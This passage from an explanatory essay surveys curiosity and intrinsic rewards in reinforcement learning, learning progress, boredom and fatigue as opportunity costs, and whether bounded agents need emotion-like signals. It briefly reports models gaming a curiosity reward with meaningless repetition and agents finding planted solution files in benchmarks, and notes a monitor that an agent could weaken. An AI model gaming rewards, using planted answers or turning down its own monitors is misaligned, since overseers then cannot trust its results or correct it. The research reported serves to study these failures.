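Suppose a robot gets one point for reaching a charger, which takes ten correct turns in a row with four directions to choose from each time. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly once in a million. Until it first succeeds, every reward and value estimate is zero, so the prediction error at each step is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The robot therefore learns nothing from its failures and keeps choosing at random.

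Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested an agent on a task with a rare reward in the video game Doom. The agent had to find a vest in nine connected rooms, and its only reward from the game was one point for reaching it. From a starting room about 270 steps away by the best route, a standard learning algorithm scored 0%, while the same algorithm with an added reward for curiosity scored 100%. Pathak and colleagues point out that people also live with rare rewards. For example, the prospect of a good job gives a three-year-old in a playground no useful signal, but she has no trouble finding things to do.

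Engineers usually add the curiosity reward to the task reward:

*total reward = task reward + β × curiosity reward*

The constant β sets how much weight curiosity gets. Moerland and colleagues treat intrinsic rewards like this one as the learning agent's counterpart to appraisals, such as the judgement that a situation is new.

### Rewarding surprise

One way to measure curiosity is to have the agent predict what its next action will lead to, then reward it for being wrong. Pathak and colleagues used this formula:

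*curiosity reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²*

Here *s′* is the next state, *φ(s′)* is a short list of numbers that summarises it, *φ̂(s′)* is the agent's prediction of that list, and *η* is a scaling constant. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. If the agent predicts (0.2, 0.5) and observes (0.8, 0.5), and *η* is 1, the reward is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Once the agent learns to predict 0.7 for the first number, the reward falls to 0.005, and it does better to explore elsewhere.

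The summary *φ* matters because most of what an agent sees is irrelevant to it. An agent that tried to predict every pixel would stay curious forever about leaves moving in a breeze. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained a network to infer from two successive views which action the agent had taken between them. The leaves don't help with this, so the summary tends to omit them. When the researchers replaced 40% of the agent's picture with white noise, the agent still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

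They also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying sent it back to places it already knew. A pit 38% of the way through stopped it because jumping across takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent never saw the far side, so it had no prediction errors from there to motivate it to cross.

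### Playing without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried the same kind of reward in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with no task reward. They used the game scores only to measure how well the agents did. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn a lot about a game just by trying to stay alive.

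One version of the curious agent scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, which are harder to predict. Losing the last life resets the bricks to a familiar pattern, so the agent learns to stay alive. When curious agents controlled both sides of Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the game's emulator.

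In a few games, curious agents did worse than agents that acted at random. Burda and colleagues suspect that following curiosity often raises the score because game designers put interesting things on the way to the points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that curiosity can teach skills, but weaker evidence that it will teach the skills people want, such as stacking boxes neatly in a warehouse.

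The same year, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a reward that doesn't involve predicting the future. They took a neural network with random settings, froze it, and trained a second network to imitate its output:

*curiosity reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²*

In this formula, *x* is what the agent currently sees, *f* is the frozen network and *f̂* is the imitator. The frozen network's outputs are meaningless, but the imitator copies them well only for inputs like those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached somewhere new.

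They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores an underground maze, collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles, often going hundreds of steps between rewards. After nearly two billion frames of play, the agent's average score was 8,152. The average human scores 4,753, the best earlier method had reached 3,700, and the same algorithm without the curiosity reward got 2,497. The method was the first to beat the average human without training on human play or using the game's internal memory.

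The method worked less well in other games. It scored nothing in Pitfall!, and in Private Eye it got 8,666 points against 69,571 for the average human. Even in Montezuma's Revenge it rarely finished the first level, which has four keys and six doors. A player has to leave two easy doors shut to save keys for the last two doors, and the agent's curiosity did not reward it enough for saving them.

Curiosity also made the agent reckless. Once it had collected every reward it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or step in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because an agent rarely survives long in them. An animal with this kind of curiosity would need something like fear to keep it away from danger.

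### The noisy TV

A prediction can be wrong because the agent has seen too few examples, because the outcome is random, because the agent's model is too simple or lacks information, or because its training went badly. Only the lack of examples is a good reason to explore. An agent rewarded for every kind of error may keep watching a television that shows static, because it can never predict the next picture. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991.

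In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training. The summary that filters out leaves does not filter out the television, because the agent now causes the changes on the screen, so they help to identify its actions.

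The problem also arises by accident. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, the game sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next state scored 400 points. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether one more step would take it through the door.

### Rewarding progress

Schmidhuber's solution was to reward the agent for improving its predictions and not for the errors themselves. Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later developed the idea as a theory of how children and robots choose what to explore. The reward is called learning progress:

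*learning progress = prediction error before learning − prediction error after learning*

Suppose an agent can watch two screens, a TV that shows 0 or 10 with equal probability and a dial that always shows 5. The agent first predicts 0 for both, and after each long visit to a screen it moves its prediction for that screen halfway towards the average of what it saw. Its successive predictions for each screen are therefore 0, 2.5, 3.75, 4.38 and 4.69.

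| Visit | Average squared error, TV | Progress since last visit, TV | Average squared error, dial | Progress since last visit, dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | – | 25.0 | – |
| 2 | 31.3 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 26.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 25.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 25.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The error on the dial soon disappears, but the error on the TV never drops below 25, because even the best prediction is always wrong by 5. An agent that seeks prediction errors will watch the TV forever. Learning progress is the same on both screens and falls to zero, so an agent that seeks progress loses interest in the TV as quickly as in the dial. It still watches the TV for a while, which is reasonable because it has to learn the average.

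In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Measuring it directly means keeping an old copy of the model and running it beside the new one. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead train a second network to predict how large the previous model's error would have been, then subtract the current model's actual error to get the reward. They prove that, if the noise in the observations follows a bell curve, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

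They tested several kinds of curiosity in a task in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. In the noisy version, the agent could use an extra control that replaced its view with random numbers. The table gives the average percentage of the car's possible situations that the agent visited:

| What the agent gets rewards for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (the method of Pathak and colleagues) | 90.9 | 12.8 |
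| Error in imitating a random network | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |

Learning progress lost the least when the researchers added noise, but it was not the best reward without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because the researchers ran each method only five times and the results for learning progress varied widely. Noise also hurts the imitation method, because a screen of random numbers keeps supplying new inputs to imitate. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues got a respectable score within 20 million steps, while imitating a random network took 50 million.

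### Curiosity in training language models

Engineers often train language models to reason by giving them maths problems and rewarding them only if the final answer is right. This is the same problem the robot had with its ten turns, but with thousands of words instead of turns. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration in this kind of training comes mainly from randomness in word choice, but researchers have begun to add curiosity rewards.

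In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) reward a model for lines of reasoning it has rarely tried. A model almost never writes the same long text twice, so they estimate how often it has reached similar points in its reasoning instead of counting exact repetitions. Each time the model reaches a point, they flip a set of coins worth +1 or −1 and train a second network to predict the results. Because the flips are random, the network learns to output the average of those it has seen for similar points. The square of that average is 1 after one visit and 1/*n* on average after *n* visits, so a large square means that the reasoning is unfamiliar.

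On six sets of maths problems, the reward raised the average share of correct answers from 40.5% to 42.2% with one training algorithm and from 42.2% to 44.9% with another. With the first algorithm, the model solved 18 of 30 problems from a 2025 competition at least once in 256 attempts, up from 15 without the reward, but the share solved this way fell slightly on three of the other sets. The researchers also had to withhold the reward for meaningless repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters, because the model could otherwise produce these just to collect it, a problem similar to the noisy TV.

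*CDE* (2025) reports consistent gains on difficult maths benchmarks from a related method. One of its rewards depends on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model's text is by the model's own estimate. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) object that such a reward encourages varied output and has nothing to do with learning about the world. This objection is strong for a model that acts in the world but weaker for maths problems. Zhang and colleagues point out that in maths the next state is just the text so far plus one more word, so there is no outside world to predict.

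Learning progress can also help an agent decide what to practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a small language model to play a text game with 25,000 goals, such as picking up an object or raising an animal. About 80% of the goals were impossible because the scene lacked something they required. The model estimated its own chance of success at each goal, and the training program usually picked goals in proportion to their learning progress:

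*progress on a goal = |chance of success now − chance of success some time ago|*

If the model's chance of reaching a goal has risen from 20% to 45%, its progress on that goal is 0.25. Goals it has mastered and goals that are impossible both score zero. Because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, the model also returns to goals it is starting to forget.

After 500,000 attempts, this method was the only one to reach at least 90% success in every category of goal without human help. A version that used goals people had already sorted into groups learned faster. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the result to real-world learning because the model and the game were small.

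### Language-model agents after training

These methods work during training, while engineers are adjusting the model's internal settings. When people use the model, those settings usually stay fixed and only the text in front of it changes. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore argue that today's agents explore at random, not out of curiosity. They argue that a curious agent has to predict how its surroundings will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly for what it expects to learn, and keep the improvement after the conversation ends.

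A few experimental systems use something close to curiosity to guide exploration. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as results come in. It worked best with prediction error as its reward, because learning progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery measures how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the size of the change to guide its search for further hypotheses.

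Engineers might be able to measure learning progress with little compute by taking a model that adapts to the text in its input and comparing its predictions with and without a new observation. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) proves that this method can't, in general, give an unbiased measure when actions change the state of the world. It does work in simpler cases, such as choosing which experiment to run next when the experiments don't affect one another.

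Ordinary agents may lack an even more basic kind of curiosity. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, put complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests for agents. On a test of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw a note in 97.5% of its attempts explaining that a certain command would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5%. On a test of command-line work, three models came across the solution in about 80% of attempts, but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%.

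A model trained not to cheat might leave the solution file alone, so some of the gap may not be a lack of curiosity. But such training doesn't explain why adding a text-editing tool made agents less likely to look at a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with more tools fall back on habits from training instead of examining their surroundings. Giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised its use of the solutions on the command-line test from 11% to 37%. The study tested open-weight models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, which may do better.

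### Boredom and fatigue as the cost of continuing

Pathak and colleagues saw behavior in their Mario agent that they called "vaguely analogous to boredom". After the agent had learned on the first level, they continued training it on the third with curiosity as its only reward. It could not get past a certain point and already knew everything up to there, so its rewards dropped almost to zero. Its skills then decayed, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98.

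Human boredom is unpleasant and makes people look for something else to do, so it is more than a lack of reward. An agent can get a similar effect by comparing an activity's learning progress with its usual rate. If it usually makes 2 points of learning progress per minute, an activity that yields none has an advantage of −2, and the agent will learn to avoid it.

*On the Function of Boredom* describes boredom as an emotion that prompts people to pursue a different goal. As a person works on something, success and failure both affect them less and less, a sign that persisting has become less rewarding and that an alternative might be more so. *Psychological time as information* instead treats boredom as an alarm that a person is processing less information than the mind needs to work well.

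Robert Kurzban and colleagues (2013) proposed a similar explanation for mental fatigue, in which the feeling of effort measures the opportunity cost of continuing, rather than the depletion of a limited resource as in the traditional account. The opportunity cost is the value of the best thing a person could be doing instead. *Feeling the force* explains that, on this theory, one alternative is always available, because anyone can daydream at any time and enjoy it immediately.

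Suppose a man is proofreading a report, and each minute of work is worth 6 points to him at first, while daydreaming is worth 2. After an hour he has found the worst mistakes, so another minute is worth only 3. A friend has sent him a message, and answering it is worth 4. He now feels tired of the report, though he hasn't run out of anything. If the friend offered him a lot of money to finish, he would probably find the energy. Easy work tires him less because he can daydream while doing it.

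The theory depends on the mind's limits, because doing something has an opportunity cost only if it prevents you from doing something else. It covers tiredness from working on a task, but not tiredness from a night without sleep.

Mayank Agrawal, Marcelo Mattar, Jonathan Cohen and Nathaniel Daw (2022) gave this idea a formal basis in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*. They treat boredom as the value of exploring the world and fatigue as the value of stopping to think, for example by going over past experience. Exploring and thinking both give up reward now to improve later decisions.

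Suppose a mining robot collects 5 lumps of ore an hour and has ten hours left. It could spend an hour exploring, with a 20% chance of finding a seam that yields 10 lumps an hour. Exploring gives up 5 lumps and gains 0.2 × 5 × 9 = 9 on average, so the robot should be bored enough to explore. With four hours left, the average gain is only 0.2 × 5 × 3 = 3, so it should keep mining. The calculation is the same if the robot instead spends the hour planning a route that would certainly add one lump an hour. The benefit of thinking should also grow as the robot accumulates unreviewed experience, which would explain why fatigue builds up during a task.

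### Evidence for and against the opportunity-cost account

People behave as if their time has value. Animals that forage well leave a food source when their time would be worth more elsewhere, and *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* reports a similar effect in people, who were less willing to keep waiting when money was coming in faster. A running estimate of the recent reward rate would be enough to produce this behavior, and it is as easy to keep as the single number for mood in the momentum theory.

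Boredom also changes choices. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* describes an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between two options, one with more monotonous stimulation than the other. They developed a bias against the more monotonous option, and this bias correlated with how bored they said they were. The results were the same in the laboratory and online.

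The evidence on effort fits less well. If felt effort reflects what people give up by continuing, it should rise during a long task and make them reluctant to repeat it. *Mental effort and discomfort* reports that during a demanding memory task, people's effort ratings tended to fall while their discomfort ratings rose. Discomfort also predicted whether they were willing to repeat the task, but effort didn't. Discomfort may therefore be a better candidate for the signal Kurzban and colleagues had in mind.

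*A plausible link between the time-on-task effect and the sequential task effect* found that boredom contributed notably to the decline in performance during long tasks, but the results suggested that another mechanism was also at work. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* describes the choice between depletion and cost-benefit theories as unresolved. The two are partly compatible, since a person might count energy use as one of the costs of continuing.

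*The Role of Subjective Expectations for Exhaustion and Recovery* proposes that expectations also affect the signal, because people interpret it differently depending on whether they regard an activity as work or leisure. Someone who keeps thinking of better things to do would feel exhausted at work, but on holiday would feel that they aren't recovering. If that is right, the feeling of fatigue doesn't directly measure the value of what the person is giving up.

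### How well the formulas describe human curiosity

An agent that seeks learning progress should prefer tasks of intermediate difficulty. Suppose an hour of practice would raise a pianist's chance of playing an easy piece correctly from 97% to 98%, a moderately hard one from 50% to 60%, and a very hard one from 1% to 2%. She would improve ten times as much on the moderately hard piece as on either of the others, so the formula gives it the highest value.

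Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) similarly found in *The Goldilocks Effect* that seven- and eight-month-old babies were most likely to look away from sequences of events that were either very predictable or very surprising. Alexandr Ten and colleagues (2021) let adults choose freely among several learning activities and compared models of their choices. The models that fitted best included learning progress, and this finding inspired Hou and colleagues' method.

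The same study found that people also used their success rate to avoid tasks that were too easy. An agent that follows learning progress alone needs to know only whether it is improving, not how well it is doing.

The formula also gives a score of zero both to tasks that are too easy and to tasks that are too hard, but people seem to dislike the two in different ways. In *Too hard, too easy, or just right?*, Embrey, Mason and Newell (2024) note that people often give up money or time to avoid mental effort, yet get bored when they can't engage their minds and will then sometimes choose more effort. A signal that distinguishes boredom from struggle is more useful than one that only prompts a person to stop, because a bored person needs more of a challenge and a struggling one needs less.

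People may also be more vulnerable to noisy TVs than the formula implies. In the experiment on monotonous stimulation, entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable a sequence is, was a major predictor of people's choices. Fair coin flips have the highest entropy possible for a sequence with two outcomes, but you learn nothing more from them once you know that the coin is fair. Someone who chooses for entropy will keep watching anyway.

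With each of these formulas, someone has to decide what the agent should predict. Learning progress can rank the questions an agent already has, but it doesn't supply new ones. Amayuelas and colleagues regard generating new questions as the main thing missing from artificial curiosity. They say AutoDiscovery comes closest because it chooses its own questions, but only about data that people have given it. Children come up with their own questions, often about things they cannot observe.

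## Whether any bounded agent needs these signals

Curiosity, mood and quick valuations each help some agents with some tasks. The strongest version of the convergence argument is that no agent with limited time, knowledge or computing power could cope well without functional emotions. The best formal support for this claim comes from research on whether an agent should have the same goals as its designer.

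### The optimal reward problem

Suppose an engineer wants a chess program to win. She could give it one point for a win and nothing otherwise, but then it would get no feedback until the end of each game. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) suggests that it might help to also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen, even though the engineer doesn't care about queens in themselves. The engineer's score, which measures how well the program does, is then different from the program's reward, which guides its moves.

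The optimal reward problem is to find the agent's reward that leads to the highest score for the designer:

*best reward = arg max over R of E[U(h)], where h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩*

- *G(R)* is the agent, with all its limits, when it tries to maximise the reward *R*.
- *M* is the environment, and *h* is the history of everything that happens when the agent acts in it.
- *U(h)* is the designer's score for that history, and *E* is the average over the histories that could occur.

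The designer tries many rewards and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the designer's own score is among the rewards tried, the chosen reward can't do worse than it.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to animals, with evolution as the designer and reproductive success as the score. On their account, eating, sex and play are rewarding because they led to more offspring, though play did so less directly. In one of their simulations, two boxes contained no food for the first half of an agent's life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions they tried still favoured opening boxes, so the agent was ready when food appeared in the second half.

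An unbounded agent gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's score, because by maximising the score directly it can find the rule for choosing actions that scores highest on average. A bounded agent can use fewer rules, and the one it finds by trying to maximise the score may be poor. Sorg points out that a different reward doesn't obviously help, because an agent that is bad at maximising one reward is generally bad at maximising others. To help, the new reward has to suit the agent's particular weakness.

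### A bird with no memory

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested the idea with a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid. The grid has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has looked. But it learns a model of its world and can plan with it as far ahead as necessary.

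The designer's score is the number of worms eaten. The researchers searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for doing something the bird hasn't done lately. They found this one:

*reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)*

Here *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If that was ten steps ago, the novelty part is worth 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times as much as a meal.

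| Type of bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.0086 |
| Random choices | 6.0 |
| Best mixture of eating and novelty | 74.5 |
| Unbounded bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. The bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, although the new worm was always somewhere else. When Singh and colleagues ran much the same experiment with lifetimes of 10,000 steps, such birds ate about one worm each.

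In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could always find the best route, so no other reward improved on the reward for eating. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward was. For birds in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal and sometimes made up for planning two fewer steps ahead. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit. If they are right, such rewards become less useful as agents gain computing power, unless their tasks get harder as well.

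### Something like anxiety, and a reversed preference

Another reward resembles fear. In a world with a dark room in the middle, the bird couldn't sense which of the room's two squares it was in. With a reward only for eating, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward included a large penalty for places where the model made errors, which Sorg compares to anxiety. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 13.8. A rounded version of the reward also worked in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm.

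The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. Sorg describes an agent that can eat worms, worth 0.04 points each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish worth 1 point each. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. An agent that lives for between 12,000 and 25,000 steps can learn to fish but has too little time left for fishing to be worthwhile, so the best reward makes worms very attractive and fish very unpleasant. For longer lives it does the opposite, so that the agent doesn't eat its bait.

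Sorg, following the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, sees a natural counterpart in the fear of snakes. People often stay afraid of a snake even after being told it is harmless. They are not very good at telling snakes apart, and testing their knowledge could kill them, so a general fear makes up for the limits of what they can safely learn.

These experiments show that a designer can improve some limited agents by giving them goals that differ from the designer's own, but not that every limited agent needs such goals. The worlds are mostly tiny, and the researchers chose the components of each reward to suit a weakness they had built in. An engineer can also remove the weakness. The bird that kept track of where it had looked did best, and it didn't need a reward for novelty.

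### Side effects and definitions

Sloman and Croucher (1981) predicted that robots will have emotions because the mechanisms robots need make emotional states possible. Many readers concluded that robots will need emotions, a reading Sloman (2004) rejects in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*. A side effect of a necessary mechanism isn't itself necessary. A petrol engine always gives off waste heat, for example, but the car doesn't need that heat to move.

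He finds a similar gap in the argument from Damasio's patients, since emotion and judgement may depend on the same damaged mechanism without either needing the other. The patients' loss of both therefore can't establish Damasio's theory by itself. The objection doesn't refute the theory, though, because Damasio also has evidence from his gambling experiments.

Sloman's broadest objection concerns the word "emotion". If the word covers every goal and preference, the claim that intelligence requires emotion means only that agents need motives to act and preferences to choose. Hume had already noted this, and the point needs no experimental evidence. If "emotion" means a state in which one part of a system disrupts another, as when someone is too upset to think, the claim is false, because such states can interfere with sensible decisions.

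However, Sloman's narrow definition makes disruption part of what an emotion is. Simon thought that emotional interruptions were usually useful, and a state can reorganise an agent's attention and priorities without harming its decisions. The convergence argument is about states of that kind, which neither of Sloman's definitions describes. His objection still means that anyone defending the argument has to say exactly what the state does before they can claim that an agent needs it.

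Sloman also doubts that such states have a mechanism in common. A woodlouse rolls into a ball when a finger touches it. A rabbit and a person may both run from a stampede, but the person's fear can be far more complex. We could use "fear" for any state in which an animal detects a need to avoid harm, but Sloman warns that this wouldn't give all cases of fear a shared ingredient, in the way that all oxides contain oxygen. If he is right, good solutions may have nothing in common except the problem they solve, which would weaken the convergence argument because it relies on them sharing a mechanism.

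### Emotion as a working part

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, had already replied to earlier versions of Sloman's argument. They were developing a system at IBM called Joshua Blue, which they hoped would learn common sense and language from experience, as a child does. They saw emotion as a component that coordinates the rest of the mind, and thought that without it a designer would have to anticipate every conflict between processes and write a response to each.

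Joshua Blue stores knowledge as a network of concepts, each with its own valence. The whole system also has an overall valence, which works like a mood, and a level of arousal. Activity flows more easily to concepts whose valence matches the mood, so in a bad mood the system tends to recall bad experiences. Arousal increases urgency and changes how widely attention spreads. Overall valence and arousal can therefore influence memory and attention throughout the system without the designer writing a rule for each case.

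Alvarado and colleagues concede that Sloman is right to ask why a system needs emotion once its designer has specified every trigger and response. Their claim applies to systems that have to learn how to connect triggers with responses. They describe what they expect from Joshua Blue but report no comparison with a similar system that lacks mood and arousal.

Sloman's objection about definitions also applies to part of their case. They doubt that human thinking is ever free of emotion, even when people notice none. If emotion is that pervasive, it is hard to say what thinking without it would be, and the claim that thinking requires emotion loses most of its content. Their point about design is stronger. The less predictable the world is, the harder it is to write responses in advance, and a general evaluation of events as good or bad can fill some of the gaps.

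### Removing the limits one at a time

It is easier to see which limits create which signals if we remove them one by one from a robot like Toda's Fungus Eater.

| Limit removed | Signals that lose most of their purpose | What the robot still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can think about only one thing at a time | Insistence and the filter, mental fatigue | A way to change what its body is doing |
| The world doesn't wait while it thinks | Interrupts and ready-made emergency responses | Prediction errors and curiosity |
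| It has several needs | Signals that rank unrelated concerns | An alarm for threats to its one goal |
| Its computing power is scarce | Quick valuations, mood as a shortcut | A way to notice events and to explore |
| It doesn't know its environment | Prediction errors, curiosity, adjustable learning rates | Quick valuations |

Removing needs makes less difference than one might expect, because even a single goal usually creates several. Toda's robot has the single goal of collecting ore, but it still has to eat, and a falling rock threatens that goal as much as it would any other.

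An agent in an unfamiliar world has to explore, but it needs a separate curiosity reward because its computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, a robot would still have to explore, but it could calculate how much each discovery would improve its later choices and explore only when the benefit was large enough. Sorg describes this ideal, called Bayes-optimal learning, as computationally infeasible. He derives a reward for visiting parts of the world where the agent's model is uncertain, which lets an agent explore efficiently with much less computation.

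A chess program has the rules and complete information about the position, but it can't examine every line of play, so it uses quick estimates of how good a position is. In a game with a clock, it also needs a rule for dividing up its time. It has only one goal, and the position doesn't change while it considers its move. Such programs are bounded agents, yet they beat the best human players without functional emotions, meaning states that respond to events by changing several parts of the system together. The strongest claim, that any bounded agent needs such states, is therefore false as it stands.

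Defenders of the claim can restrict it to agents that face several of these problems at once. Sloman (1998), in *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, proposes a design for such an agent, with one or more "alarm" systems that act on the whole agent. Sloman (2004) describes an alarm as a fast and therefore relatively stupid process that detects an urgent need for change. So he and his critics agree that such an agent needs something like an interrupt, but disagree about whether it also needs emotions.

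### Schedulers, timeouts and monitors

Language-model agents that write software or do other tasks on a computer are in a similar position. They may have to follow several instructions, other people and programs can change the files they are working on, and commands can fail unexpectedly. Engineers can add ordinary control software around such an agent. A scheduler determines which job runs next, a timeout stops any job that takes too long, and a monitor runs alongside the agent and can halt it.

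A timeout is a crude form of what Simon called impatience. A ten-minute limit stops a healthy job that needs twelve minutes, and it lets a job that froze after one minute waste nine more. A signal like boredom could do better by tracking whether the job is still making progress. But a short program can do that too, and few people would call it an emotion.

Simon requires an interrupt system to detect problems while other work is going on and to be able to set that work aside. A monitor can do both. Suppose an agent is copying a large database while a separate monitor checks the free space on the disk. When only 5% is left, the monitor pauses the copying, deletes some temporary files and lets the agent continue. Because it runs in parallel, it takes none of the agent's attention until it acts.

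However, the monitor doesn't put the agent into a new mode. Suppose any serious warning raised a single number called "caution", which fell again after a quiet hour. A higher number would make the agent check its work more often, ask before deleting anything, search its notes for similar failures and postpone minor jobs. This would be a functional emotion in the sense that matters for the convergence argument, because it responds to an appraisal and changes several parts of the agent together. Caution would also help with unforeseen problems, whereas deleting temporary files helps only with a full disk.

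Alvarado and colleagues remark that a coordinating process does the same thing whether or not we call it emotion, and that naming a variable "anger" doesn't make it emotional. By that standard, a scheduler with fixed priorities and a timeout with a fixed limit don't count as emotional, since neither evaluates events against the agent's concerns. The disk monitor does evaluate events, but only one kind, and it always responds in the same way. The caution number would count as emotional even if its designer had never thought about emotion.

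An agent in a changing world needs some way to notice urgent events and interrupt what it is doing. It also needs a way to judge options with little computation when it can't examine them fully. Ordinary software can provide both. It is less clear whether the agent also needs a single state that reorganises much of the system at once, or whether many separate monitors would work as well. The arguments above don't settle this, but an engineer could test it by giving the same tasks to both kinds of agent.

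Engineers might still want to copy one feature of human fear, which is that it operates outside conscious control. Hyvärinen argues in *Emotions and desires as interrupts* that interrupts have to work this way because they often need to break into conscious thought. He compares weakening them to switching off a fire alarm because it is too loud. An agent that can turn down its own monitor risks missing warnings in the same way.

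### What LeCun and Sutskever have said

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed similar signals in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the "cost module" in his design, which produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken rule. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort. LeCun says that basic drives and intrinsic motivations belong in this module.

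In reinforcement learning terms, immediate discomfort is a reward and the critic's prediction is a value, both with the sign reversed. Because learning can't change the hard-wired part, the agent can't train away its aversion to damage. Discomfort is central to the design, but the design isn't evidence that every agent needs emotions. Any agent built to pursue goals needs some measure of how well it is doing, which is the truism Sloman warned about.

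In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever what the machine-learning counterpart of emotion might be. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, had just described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. Like Damasio's patients, the man still did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever answered that emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing", meaning a signal of how well an agent is doing before the final result arrives. He added that machine learning had no great counterpart yet, because value functions did not play a very prominent role in current practice.

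Sutskever explained the benefit with reasoning models, which learn nothing from an attempt until it gets a score, perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps later. With a value function, a model could conclude after a thousand steps that an approach was unpromising and learn from that at once, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. He thinks evolution may have built emotions into the human value function, and that they work in so many situations because they are simple. They can also mislead people, he says, as hunger does where food is abundant.

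The story of the injured man could lead readers to the inference that Sloman criticised, although Sutskever offered it only as a suggestion. Later in the interview, he said that anything you can do with a value function you can also do without one, just more slowly. This suggests that a model doesn't strictly need such signals during training, when being slow mainly costs money. But a slower method may be useless to a robot with a car coming towards it.

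## Whether the signals appear when nobody builds them in

LeCun and Sutskever both describe signals that an engineer would deliberately build into a machine. If the convergence argument is right, such signals should also appear in some machines whose makers never thought about emotion. Researchers have looked for them in learning programs and in animals only distantly related to people, such as flies and crayfish.

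### Breeding a reward

In *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2016) summarise experiments they first published in 2014. They asked what kind of extra information best helps an agent that can't see much of its world. Their agents hunted prey on small grids, and an agent's fitness was the number of prey it caught.

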